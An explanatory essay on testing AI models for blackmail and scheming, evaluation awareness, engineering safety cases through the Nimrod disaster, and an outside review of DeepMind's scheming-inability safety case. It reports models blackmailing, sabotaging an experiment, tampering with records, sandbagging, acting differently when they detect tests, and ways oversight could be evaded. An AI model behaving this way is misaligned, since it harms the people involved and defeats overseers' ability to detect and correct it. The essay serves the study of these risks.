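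Scoring can also limit which responses a test distinguishes. If researchers record only whether blackmail occurred, they can't tell a model that quietly did its job from one that reported its concerns to the right person. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) uses a similar story about an affair and a replacement, but sorts responses into blackmail, other coercion, compliance, refusal, and reporting through legitimate channels.

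### Can the model tell?

An artificial scenario can make a model look better or worse than it is. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle far less often when its output stated that it was in a test. This complicates the realism objection, because critics of the blackmail study mostly assumed that artificiality makes a model look worse.

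A model's output doesn't always show that it has recognised a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the evidence. Anthropic used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, and found signs that the model had recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive actions. Such signs appeared in under 1% of real conversations. In a different test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts.

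Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same gap in six models with downloadable weights. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that helped separate test questions from real users' messages. It scored above 0.7 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would. So a developer can't rule out evaluation awareness from a model's answers alone. The result doesn't show that the models "know" they are in a test in any richer sense, and Summerfield and colleagues had already warned against treating an ability to tell tests from conversations as self-knowledge.

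To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition themselves. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed Kyle in the original scenario, but did so about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found a similar effect on covert rule-breaking, which rose when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and fell when they added reasoning about being in a test. These experiments are stronger evidence than the original 55% and 6.5%, because the researchers controlled the supposed cause. But interfering with a network can disrupt other things. Some of the models that Heidari and colleagues altered began to produce empty or garbled answers when the changes were too large.

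Vishwarupe and colleagues work out how a model's recognising the test affects different safety claims. A claim that a model can do something still holds if it is limited to the test conditions, but a claim about how often the model does it becomes weaker. A claim that bad behaviour stays below some limit may be the opposite of the truth. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit is 10%, so it seems to pass. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%.

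Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. METR, another independent evaluator, has cited evaluation awareness in objecting to Anthropic's risk reporting.

Others have tried to make the tests more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within 2.6 times those in real use, while traditional tests produced much higher rates. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) takes tasks that the institute's own staff had given to a coding agent and reruns them in a testing environment. If the model becomes suspicious only in the second setting, something about the environment must be the cause. A model made suspicious by the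 task itself will also be suspicious in real use, so the test may still be a fair guide.

### What a score of zero is worth

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. People who distrusted the 96% because the scenario was artificial should be equally careful with the zero, which comes from the same scenario.

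The results for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 call for further caution because Anthropic trained both models on invented dilemmas much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that this kind of training can remove the behaviour researchers are measuring without making a model much safer in general. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas.

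Training on reasons worked better than training on examples of good behaviour alone. In one experiment, about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI system advises a person facing a moral dilemma, worked just as well. Because those conversations look nothing like the blackmail scenario, the improvement is less likely to be limited to the test. Kutasov and colleagues still caution that a misbehaviour rate of zero on the test does not guarantee safety in every situation.

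In summer 2026, tests of other behaviour supported that caution. In a scenario about an AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment it had objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other eleven models, one did so once and the rest never did. In another scenario, a company founder asked for help hiding a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they had developed each scenario by trying it on particular models.

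The tests showed that a model can resort to blackmail, and the objection that the scenario was unrealistic did not change that. But the objection did rule out using the 96% blackmail rate as an estimate of risk in ordinary use. It helped most when critics and researchers changed one feature of the scenario and ran it again, which showed how much a single instruction or an extra option could affect the result. Work on evaluation awareness then extended the objection to reassuring results, so a developer who cites a blackmail rate of zero now has to consider whether the model recognised the test.

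## How safety engineers record assumptions: the Nimrod aircraft

A developer who tests AI models has to keep track of many doubts, such as whether a model has recognised a test. Safety engineers in older industries have ways to record and answer such doubts. They also have a well-documented example of a safety case that took its conclusion for granted, the one for the Nimrod aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Nobody had shot at the aircraft; fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a pipe in the lower fuselage that carried air at around 400 degrees. The crew couldn't get to the pipe's compartment, which had no automatic fire extinguisher.

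The Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod only a year before XV230 was lost. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

### "Safe anyway"

The danger had built up over twenty years. The manufacturer fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, its successor added a branch for a cooling system in about 1979, and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling followed in about 1989. Work on the safety case began in 2001. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, did the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

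According to Haddon-Cave, most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained unresolved. The Ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

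Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence that an aircraft is safe than it seems. Suppose a flaw destroys an aircraft once in every 100,000 flights on average. A fleet that has made 50,000 flights still has about a 61% chance of never having had such an accident. The Nimrod's record also came partly from easier conditions. For much of that time the fleet had no permanent refuelling equipment, and from the late 1990s the Air Force flew its ageing Nimrods much harder, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The old record's relevance to the newer use is therefore open to challenge.

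The assumption that the aircraft was safe also made the safety case circular, because the case was supposed to establish whether it was safe. Someone who already believes the aircraft is safe sees an open hazard as unfinished paperwork rather than a possible danger.

Several people could have objected, but BAE withheld the information that would have prompted questions, and the Ministry and QinetiQ each relied on work they hadn't checked. Haddon-Cave added in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the approval took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, who knew most about the aircraft, had no part in the safety case, and very few had heard of it.

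A warning also came from outside the paperwork in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". But the Ministry's logistics organisation was being repeatedly reorganised while trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and safety was no longer its first priority.

An audit might not have helped either. A former railway inspector told the public inquiry into the fatal Ladbroke Grove train crash in London that auditors checked whether companies were following their safety cases, but seldom whether the safety cases were any good. Haddon-Cave found the same weakness in the military. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that they were for managing risk, "not assuming safety".

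### A separate symbol for assumptions

Engineers often draw a safety case as a chart, using a method called Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives each part of an argument its own symbol:

- A *goal* is a claim, such as "the system tolerates the failure of any one component".
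- A *strategy* explains how smaller claims support a larger one.
- A *solution* refers to a piece of evidence.
- A *context* element gives information that readers need to interpret a claim, such as a description of the system.
- An *assumption* is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement".
- A *justification* gives the author's reason for thinking that a claim or strategy is acceptable.

In one of the standard's examples, the strategy is to argue that the engineers have eliminated every hazard. An oval marked "A" beside the strategy contains the assumption that they have identified all the credible hazards. If they missed one, the strategy fails, however well they dealt with the others.

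Labelling an assumption doesn't make it true. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises engineers to replace assumptions with evidence from tests and analysis as a project develops. It also warns that readers find it harder to notice what a chart omits than to check what it contains, and a chart for the Nimrod would have omitted the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

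An assumption can also end up under the wrong label. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) discusses a chart that labels the statement "System has no common mode failures" as context. (A common mode failure is a single fault that disables several parts at once.) That label makes the statement look like background information, whereas labelling it an assumption would prompt a reviewer to ask how anyone knows it is true.

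When engineers cite a system's description in a safety argument, it can be unclear whether they are identifying the system or claiming that the system in use matches the description. That claim is factual, and someone has to check it. This matters for old aircraft because Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to describe them as they were designed, without considering how they had aged.

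A chart can also make an argument look better than it is. Haddon-Cave had seen some yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He cited Tim Kelly, whose doctoral thesis contained one of the first specifications of GSN. Kelly had warned that colourful diagrams can make authors and readers overconfident.

### Three ways to doubt a temperature reading

Defeaters, the doubts that a safety case has to answer, come in several kinds. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two. If a wall looks red, you have a reason to believe it is red. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a painter telling you that the wall is white. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the wall's appearance indicates its colour, such as discovering that a red lamp is shining on it. The lamp doesn't show that the wall is white, since a red wall would look red under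 it too.

Engineers often add a third kind, the *undermining* defeater, which casts doubt on the evidence itself. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) defines all three.

Here is a small safety argument about an imaginary aircraft, using the elements of GSN:

- **Goal:** Leaking fuel will not catch fire in this compartment.
- **Context:** A plan of the aircraft shows which compartment this is.
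- **Strategy:** Argue that nothing in the compartment could ignite the fuel.
- **Justification:** Fuel needs a source of ignition to start burning.
- **Assumption:** The hot-air pipe is the only possible source of ignition.
- **Smaller goal:** The outside of the pipe stays below 150 degrees.
- **Solution:** A sensor recorded the pipe's temperature during a test flight.

A reviewer could raise these doubts about the smaller goal:

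| Kind of defeater | What the reviewer points out | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A mechanic has measured 400 degrees on the outside of the pipe. | Insulate the pipe or move it. |
| Undermining | The sensor on the test flight was faulty. | Repeat the flight with a working sensor. |
| Undercutting | The sensor worked, but no hot air was going through the pipe on that flight. | Repeat the flight with hot air in the pipe. |

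The first two defeaters challenge the truth of the claim, since one gives a reason to think it is false and the other removes its support. The undercutting defeater challenges the inference. A challenge to relevance can take the same form, for example if the readings came from a new aircraft and the company is using them for one with thirty-year-old insulation. A reviewer could also challenge the assumption by pointing out that an electric pump in the compartment might produce a spark, which would leave the strategy incomplete even if the pipe were cold.

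An undercutting defeater alone doesn't establish that the pipe is hot. But the developer has to show that the aircraft is safe, so one such unanswered doubt is enough reason to withhold approval.

### Until no credible doubt remains

*Eliminative argumentation* builds a safety case around such doubts. Engineers start with a claim and list the reasons why it might be false, the evidence might be unreliable or the inference might be weak. They then try to rule out each reason, and challenge their answers in the same way. They stop at points that need no further support, such as an inference that is true by definition. Confidence grows as they eliminate doubts. In the pipe example, one flight with hot air might settle the undercutting defeater, which a hundred more flights without hot air would not address.

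This works only if somebody thinks of the important doubts and the team answers them honestly. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more thoroughly examined than it is. It recommends recording why the team included or dismissed each defeater, and what it assumed in doing so, so that others can reconsider the decision if circumstances change. Under such a rule, the Ministry's team would have had to explain in writing why H73 was "Tolerable".

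Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby combined several of these ideas in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Their safety case has a positive part, which is an argument for safety in steps as close to strict logic as possible, and a negative part, in which the team searches for defeaters and tries to resolve them. The team then lists any remaining doubts and decides whether they are acceptable. The aim is that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision", so a doubt can stay if it couldn't change the decision.

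*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the method to an invented argument about cyberattacks. One claim is that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The argument divides this response into detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the system down in an emergency. The steps fit within seven days only if each starts as soon as the previous one ends, so Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to state that timing as a separate claim, which a reviewer can doubt. The evidence for the final step is a successful shutdown rehearsal. One defeater is that staff might not follow the plan under real pressure.

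Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much the evidence has contributed. One measure of its weight is

P(C|E) − P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of the claim before seeing the evidence and P(C|E) is the probability afterwards. If a team starts out 98% sure that an aircraft is safe and ends up 99% sure, the evidence has added one percentage point. If it starts at 50%, the same final figure means that the evidence has added 49. The people who worked on the Nimrod may have been very confident by the end, but most of that confidence seems to have been there before they started.

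### Does arguing for safety make people careless?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to say so. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match those of Haddon-Cave, who complained that safety cases became "self-fulfilling prophesies" because they argued that an aircraft was safe without examining what might make it unsafe. Leveson has also suggested that regulators end up thinking like the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as opponents.

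Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, was unconvinced. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineering mailing list, he asked why the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from the same bias "in spades". In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), one expert wrote that some companies submit the same arguments about the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, and reported no systematic difference in how assessors handled them. This is one person's experience, but it is right to compare the two systems, because people who follow a checklist of required tests can also see what they hope to see.

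Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They reject some other criticisms for relying on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also point out that people could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth the cost, which is fair but doesn't reduce the bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without this bias.

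A better reply is to accept that the developer will be biased and give someone else the job of proving the developer wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this to a trial, in which nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial because there is also a prosecutor. The critics should include members of the team, then other experts in the company, and finally outsiders. An external review of a missile defence system found that it might launch by accident, and someone involved attributed this partly to the reviewers' mindset, as they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Google DeepMind has had an outside review of one of its safety cases.

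Such critics might notice that a test cited as proof that a model lacks some ability was designed on the assumption that the model lacks it. Or they might find that the developer chose an unusually hard test, which a model could fail while still being dangerous.

However, the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. Opposing biases balance each other only if the critics have read the case, can get the information they need and can delay approval. QinetiQ had not read the reports, and BAE withheld the most important fact in them.

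### What AI safety cases leave out

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare published proposals for AI safety cases with established practice in safety engineering. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea of safety cases but left out much of the work that made them useful in other fields.

Feakins and colleagues complain mainly that the AI proposals concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. In other industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. An AI developer, by contrast, might train a model, search it for dangerous behaviour and argue that it is safe because the search found little. A fuller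 case would also discuss, for example, whether to remove information about weapons from the training data.

Feakins and colleagues also find too little ordinary hazard management in AI development. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then make it less likely or less harmful, and finally ask a named person to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. They record all this in a hazard log. AI developers publish test results and discuss risks, but they have no agreed list of the hazards a safety case must cover. Some proposals consider only disasters that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, a known hazard, counts as a hazard only when the damage reaches that level.

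Another complaint is that some arguments are missing. For example, a published template for showing that a model can't cause cyber harm cites evidence for the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. A reviewer looking for an undercutting defeater therefore has no written inference to examine.

Feakins and colleagues give their own example, a GSN chart covering two hazards. One is a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals, and the other is a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each branch includes measures taken during development, at release and afterwards.

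The comparison with engines has limits. Engineers know a good deal about which design decisions make an engine safe, and their standards set how much care each level of risk requires. Feakins and colleagues accept that AI has no equivalent standards, and that many of the mathematical methods used elsewhere may not work on large neural networks. A developer could record every training decision and still not know which ones made the model safer. But the record would at least show later investigators what the developer had assumed, and developers could write the missing arguments and hazard logs without a scientific breakthrough.

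### Why a confidence figure is hard to calculate

An executive deciding whether to release a model might want a single number for how much to trust the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried to calculate one for part of an argument that a model could not cause serious cyber harm. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. If they are independent, 95% confidence in all seven requires about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993<sup>7</sup> is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in all seven falls to about 70%. A complete safety case has many more components.

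It is hard to be 99.3% sure of anything that depends on how people will behave in future. The researchers asked 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold. They showed the copies a summary of the group's answers and repeated the question for up to five rounds. The estimates for seven of the defeaters were between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the defeater that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. The estimate for the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%.

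If these eight doubts were independent, the chance that none of them was correct would be about 0.03%. That figure applies to an early draft of the safety case, and the researchers expected further work to deal with most of the doubts. Repeating the whole process ten times gave similar answers, which encouraged them. This shows only that the method is consistent, because copies of one model can agree by sharing the same mistakes.

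Human estimates may be no better. In earlier interviews with 19 safety practitioners, one had a positive view of putting numbers on confidence and 13 had a negative one. Graydon and Holloway, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, knew of little evidence that any proposed technique gives trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of a technique usually present an example with a plausible answer instead of testing it in experiments or on past cases. Bloomfield and Rushby say the absolute figures from their own method mean little. They recommend using the figures to compare versions of an argument or find its weakest parts.

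If two independent arguments support the same claim and each has an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. Adding a second argument may be easier than making every step of the first almost certain, but it helps much less if both rely on the same assumption.

The UK Ministry of Defence kept safety cases after Haddon-Cave's criticisms. It considered renaming them "risk cases" but rejected the idea, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and its *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) still uses the old term. His criticisms also influenced the notation, GSN. In 2021, GSN gained a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for a claim that a challenge has defeated, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) refers to his concerns about bias. Engineers can now show unanswered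 doubts on the chart itself, although they could already record them elsewhere, as when H73 was marked "Open" on a list in 2004.

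## "The AI cannot do this": Google DeepMind's safety case and its outside review

In 2025, Mary Phuong and her colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it was misaligned, and listed several defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) that they had not resolved. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outside team then looked for more defeaters.

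### Two abilities and sixteen tests

The argument is short:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

Phuong and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the model is misaligned, so they only have to show what it can't do, which is easier to test than its goals.

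The DeepMind researchers base their claim about stealth on a comparison with employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled to succeed. They define situational awareness as three things: knowing how companies train, use and oversee language models, applying that knowledge to the current situation, and looking for more of it. A model with none of these would not know that there was anyone to hide from.

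Eleven tests checked whether the model would notice and deal with something in its own set-up that was preventing it from finishing a task. It did not do so reliably. Five other tests measured stealth, such as whether the model could pursue a hidden goal while seeming helpful, and the researchers compared its scores with people's. These results were less clear, since the comparison went against DeepMind's claim on two of the five tests. In a test of influence over human decisions, current models swayed people 35–56% of the time without being caught.

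Phuong and colleagues pointed out many of the weaknesses themselves:

- The tests may be too hard or too specific, so a model might fail them and still manage real sabotage.
- Few people took the tests for comparison, and their scores were noisy. The pass marks were "somewhat arbitrary".
- A model might do better with improved scaffolding, or might have done badly on purpose.
- A model might act too fast for its overseers, have more opportunities to do harm than any employee, or write code that no human could follow.
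- The company might oversee AI systems less closely than it oversees people, because close oversight is expensive.

They still expected the case to hold for the near future, including for the model's immediate successors over the next four months.

### One day a week for three months

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which explained what it meant by the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They used the Assurance 2.0 method and, on Nancy Leveson's advice, set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

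Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing the tests and for being unusually explicit about its reasoning, but they couldn't tell what purpose the safety case served. The published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, which suggests it may have helped to justify using the model. However, the September 2025 version of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls the company's approach to misalignment "exploratory" and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

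The reviewers chose to judge the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which affects how much weight their criticisms deserve. For example, they complain that the case has no hazard log, numerical risk target or estimate of the remaining risk. DeepMind could reply that it had published a research paper, which doesn't need these things. That reply would be fair unless someone at the company also used the paper to justify deploying the model.

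### Both abilities, or either

Suppose a safe needs both a key and a code to open. Its owner can keep a thief out by guarding either one. If the key or the code alone would open it, the owner has to guard both. If someone has left the door open, guarding the key and the code won't keep the thief out.

DeepMind's case works the same way. If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of them, but if either is enough, the developer must show that it lacks both. In the table's hypothetical example, a developer is 90% sure that its model lacks each ability, and the two judgements are independent.

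| What severe harm requires | What the developer must show | Chance that this is false |
|---|---|---|
| Both abilities | The model lacks at least one | 1% |
| Either ability | The model lacks both | 19% |
| Neither ability | Something these tests don't measure | Unknown |

The 1% is probably too low, because all of DeepMind's evidence comes from the same kind of test. If half of the developer's 10% doubt about each ability is the possibility that the model is hiding both, the 1% rises to about 5%.

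Barrett and colleagues argue that either ability alone could be enough for a model to do harm. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might do harm if someone has given it the information it needs. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or do harm openly with the help of people who approve. The reviewers therefore recommend showing that the model lacks both abilities.

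They raised this point while checking whether the argument was logically valid, and it is. If severe harm needs both abilities, a model that lacks one can't cause it. Their examples instead challenge the first premise, and DeepMind could answer some of them. Harm that staff knowingly support isn't covert, so it isn't scheming. And a model that has been told about its situation arguably has situational awareness, wherever the information came from. But the tests didn't give the model all the information it might receive in deployment, so if DeepMind gives this second answer, a low score wouldn't show that the model lacks situational awareness there.

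The evidence for the premise was also thin. DeepMind cited two works to show that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of them also discusses alignment failures that don't require it. In its diagram, DeepMind promised "threat modelling and examples" to support the claim that oversight stops most people from doing severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing the model to employees.

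### Do accidents count?

According to that diagram, humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". Barrett and colleagues give two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

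Nobody at either company was scheming, so DeepMind could reply that its claim was only about people who intend harm. The claim's purpose was to work out how stealthy a saboteur would have to be. Accidents don't show this, because someone who makes a mistake isn't hiding anything.

This reply works only if DeepMind rewords the claim, because the CrowdStrike incident contradicts the current wording. Even the reworded claim looks weaker after the incident, because reviewers check an update for faults and can't see its author's motives. A fault that got through by accident might also have got through if the author had intended it.

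But the accidents don't show how easily a saboteur would succeed. Suppose a company's checks miss one dangerous fault in a thousand. If its staff make a thousand such mistakes, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. A saboteur who tries once has a 0.1% chance, and one who keeps trying will probably attract attention. An AI system that writes a large share of a company's code is more worrying, because it has far more opportunities than any employee. Phuong and colleagues had already listed this as a weakness.

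Knight Capital is also a flawed counterexample because it lost less than half of the $1 billion at which the reviewers' own definition of severe harm starts. Société Générale, which they also mention, is a better one. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader deliberately hid enormous unauthorised bets. To answer this example, DeepMind would have to argue that he was among the humans most skilled at concealment.

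### How severe, and inside what?

The safety case does not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind describes it as harm from incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves society to decide which incidents qualify. The reviewers answered that until society decides, the developer has to say what its safety case covers. They themselves defined severe harm as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, at least a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties.

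Which counterexamples count depends on how "severe" is defined. The CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' threshold, but DeepMind could say that it did not significantly harm humanity. Leaving the term vague also risks making the argument circular, because the first premise becomes true by definition if "severe" gradually comes to mean "too large for anyone but a master saboteur". DeepMind could prevent this by stating a figure.

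The term "internal deployment" is also unclear. Under the standard definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes, a safety case should cover "a given operating environment". But the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind meant its own laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes Chrome and Android, each with billions of users.

The reviewers also could not tell exactly what the system was. A model in use usually has tools, stored memory, permissions and people supervising it. The reviewers drew up a description with eleven components, but the tests covered only the language model itself. Stored memory could let a model learn about its situation over many sessions, and most of the tests lasted only one session.

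These are challenges to relevance. DeepMind could respond by naming the teams, tools and permissions that the case covers. That narrower claim would be easier to defend, but the company would need another safety case before giving the model to anyone else.

The case also can't hold forever. Stealth draws on planning, creativity and a sense of what other people are thinking, all of which make an AI product more useful. Google DeepMind is therefore trying to build some of the abilities whose absence keeps the model safe. The reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to specify what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

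METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents inside Google and three other companies. It concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. This makes it risky to keep citing DeepMind's safety case for newer models, though it doesn't refute the case, which was about severe harm and had passed its four-month limit. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April, now includes stealth and situational awareness among the abilities it tracks.

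### Harm without scheming

DeepMind's main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The claim doesn't mention scheming, although the rest of the argument is entirely about it. The reviewers understood this omission as a deliberate assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Tests of stealth and situational awareness can't establish that.

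In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives an AI coding agent too much access. The agent changes some settings, a colleague approves the changes, and under ordinary traffic they bring down cloud services that hospitals and airlines rely on. The agent could cause this without stealth, situational awareness or even misalignment. In another scenario, staff hand over so much of their work to AI systems that nobody understands it well enough to notice when something goes wrong.

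One remedy the reviewers suggest is for DeepMind to restrict the main claim to scheming. That restriction would be what Musgrave called a domain assumption, and harm from a careless engineer would no longer count against the case. It would still count against anyone who cited the case to show that Gemini was safe to use. DeepMind would need other arguments for harms that don't involve scheming, and would have to check for gaps between the arguments. For example, an argument about misuse alone might miss the harm a person could do by misusing a model that is also scheming.

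### Failing on purpose

A model with good situational awareness might work out why someone is testing it and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score could then mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has a certain ability, and tests for it. A model without the ability always fails the test, and a model with it passes 90% of the time if it tries. When the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 4%. But if a model with the ability would hide it half the time, the same failure lowers the chance only to about 19%. If such a model would always hide the ability, the chance stays at 30% and the test is useless.

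Barrett and colleagues say that the case "assumes the very capability absence it is trying to demonstrate". This would challenge the case's coherence, but it overstates the problem. DeepMind doesn't use the model's inability as a premise, and it admits that the model might have been sandbagging. That possibility weakens the inference from "the model failed" to "the model can't". The reviewers also ask for proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, which no test could provide.

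Developers can still make deliberate underperformance less likely. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which covers cyberattack risk, suggests fine-tuning the model on examples of the task. A scheming model should find it hard to keep failing while its developers train it to succeed, unless its abilities have suddenly jumped. This may not work if the examples are poor or the training doesn't carry over to new tasks. The reviewers found that DeepMind had used no such safeguard. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

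### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. The reviewers weren't trying to show that the model would cause severe harm.

One challenge is about the tests. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness check for nearly the same thing, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. They think only two of the five stealth tests give DeepMind's claim much support, and two others are weak evidence against it. They conclude that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show these abilities on these tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use. This challenges the inference from the test results to what Gemini can do in use, and DeepMind could respond by running more varied tests on the whole system.

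The same counter-case includes a broader objection. Where a failure could be catastrophic, safety engineers typically want its probability to be around one in a billion, and the reviewers say that nobody can establish this for any system just by watching how it behaves. Reaching 95% confidence through tests alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. DeepMind could reply that it was aiming for a less demanding standard, but it would then have to specify that standard.

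Another counter-case disputes the claim that overseeing AI systems works at least as well as overseeing employees. Copies of a model can all make the same mistake at once, and they produce more than people can read. Reviewers get tired and come to trust the output. The model may also help write the monitoring software. DeepMind acknowledged several of these problems but didn't show that its oversight could handle them. Argument can't settle whether it could, but DeepMind could test this by planting harmful changes in its code and counting how many its staff catch.

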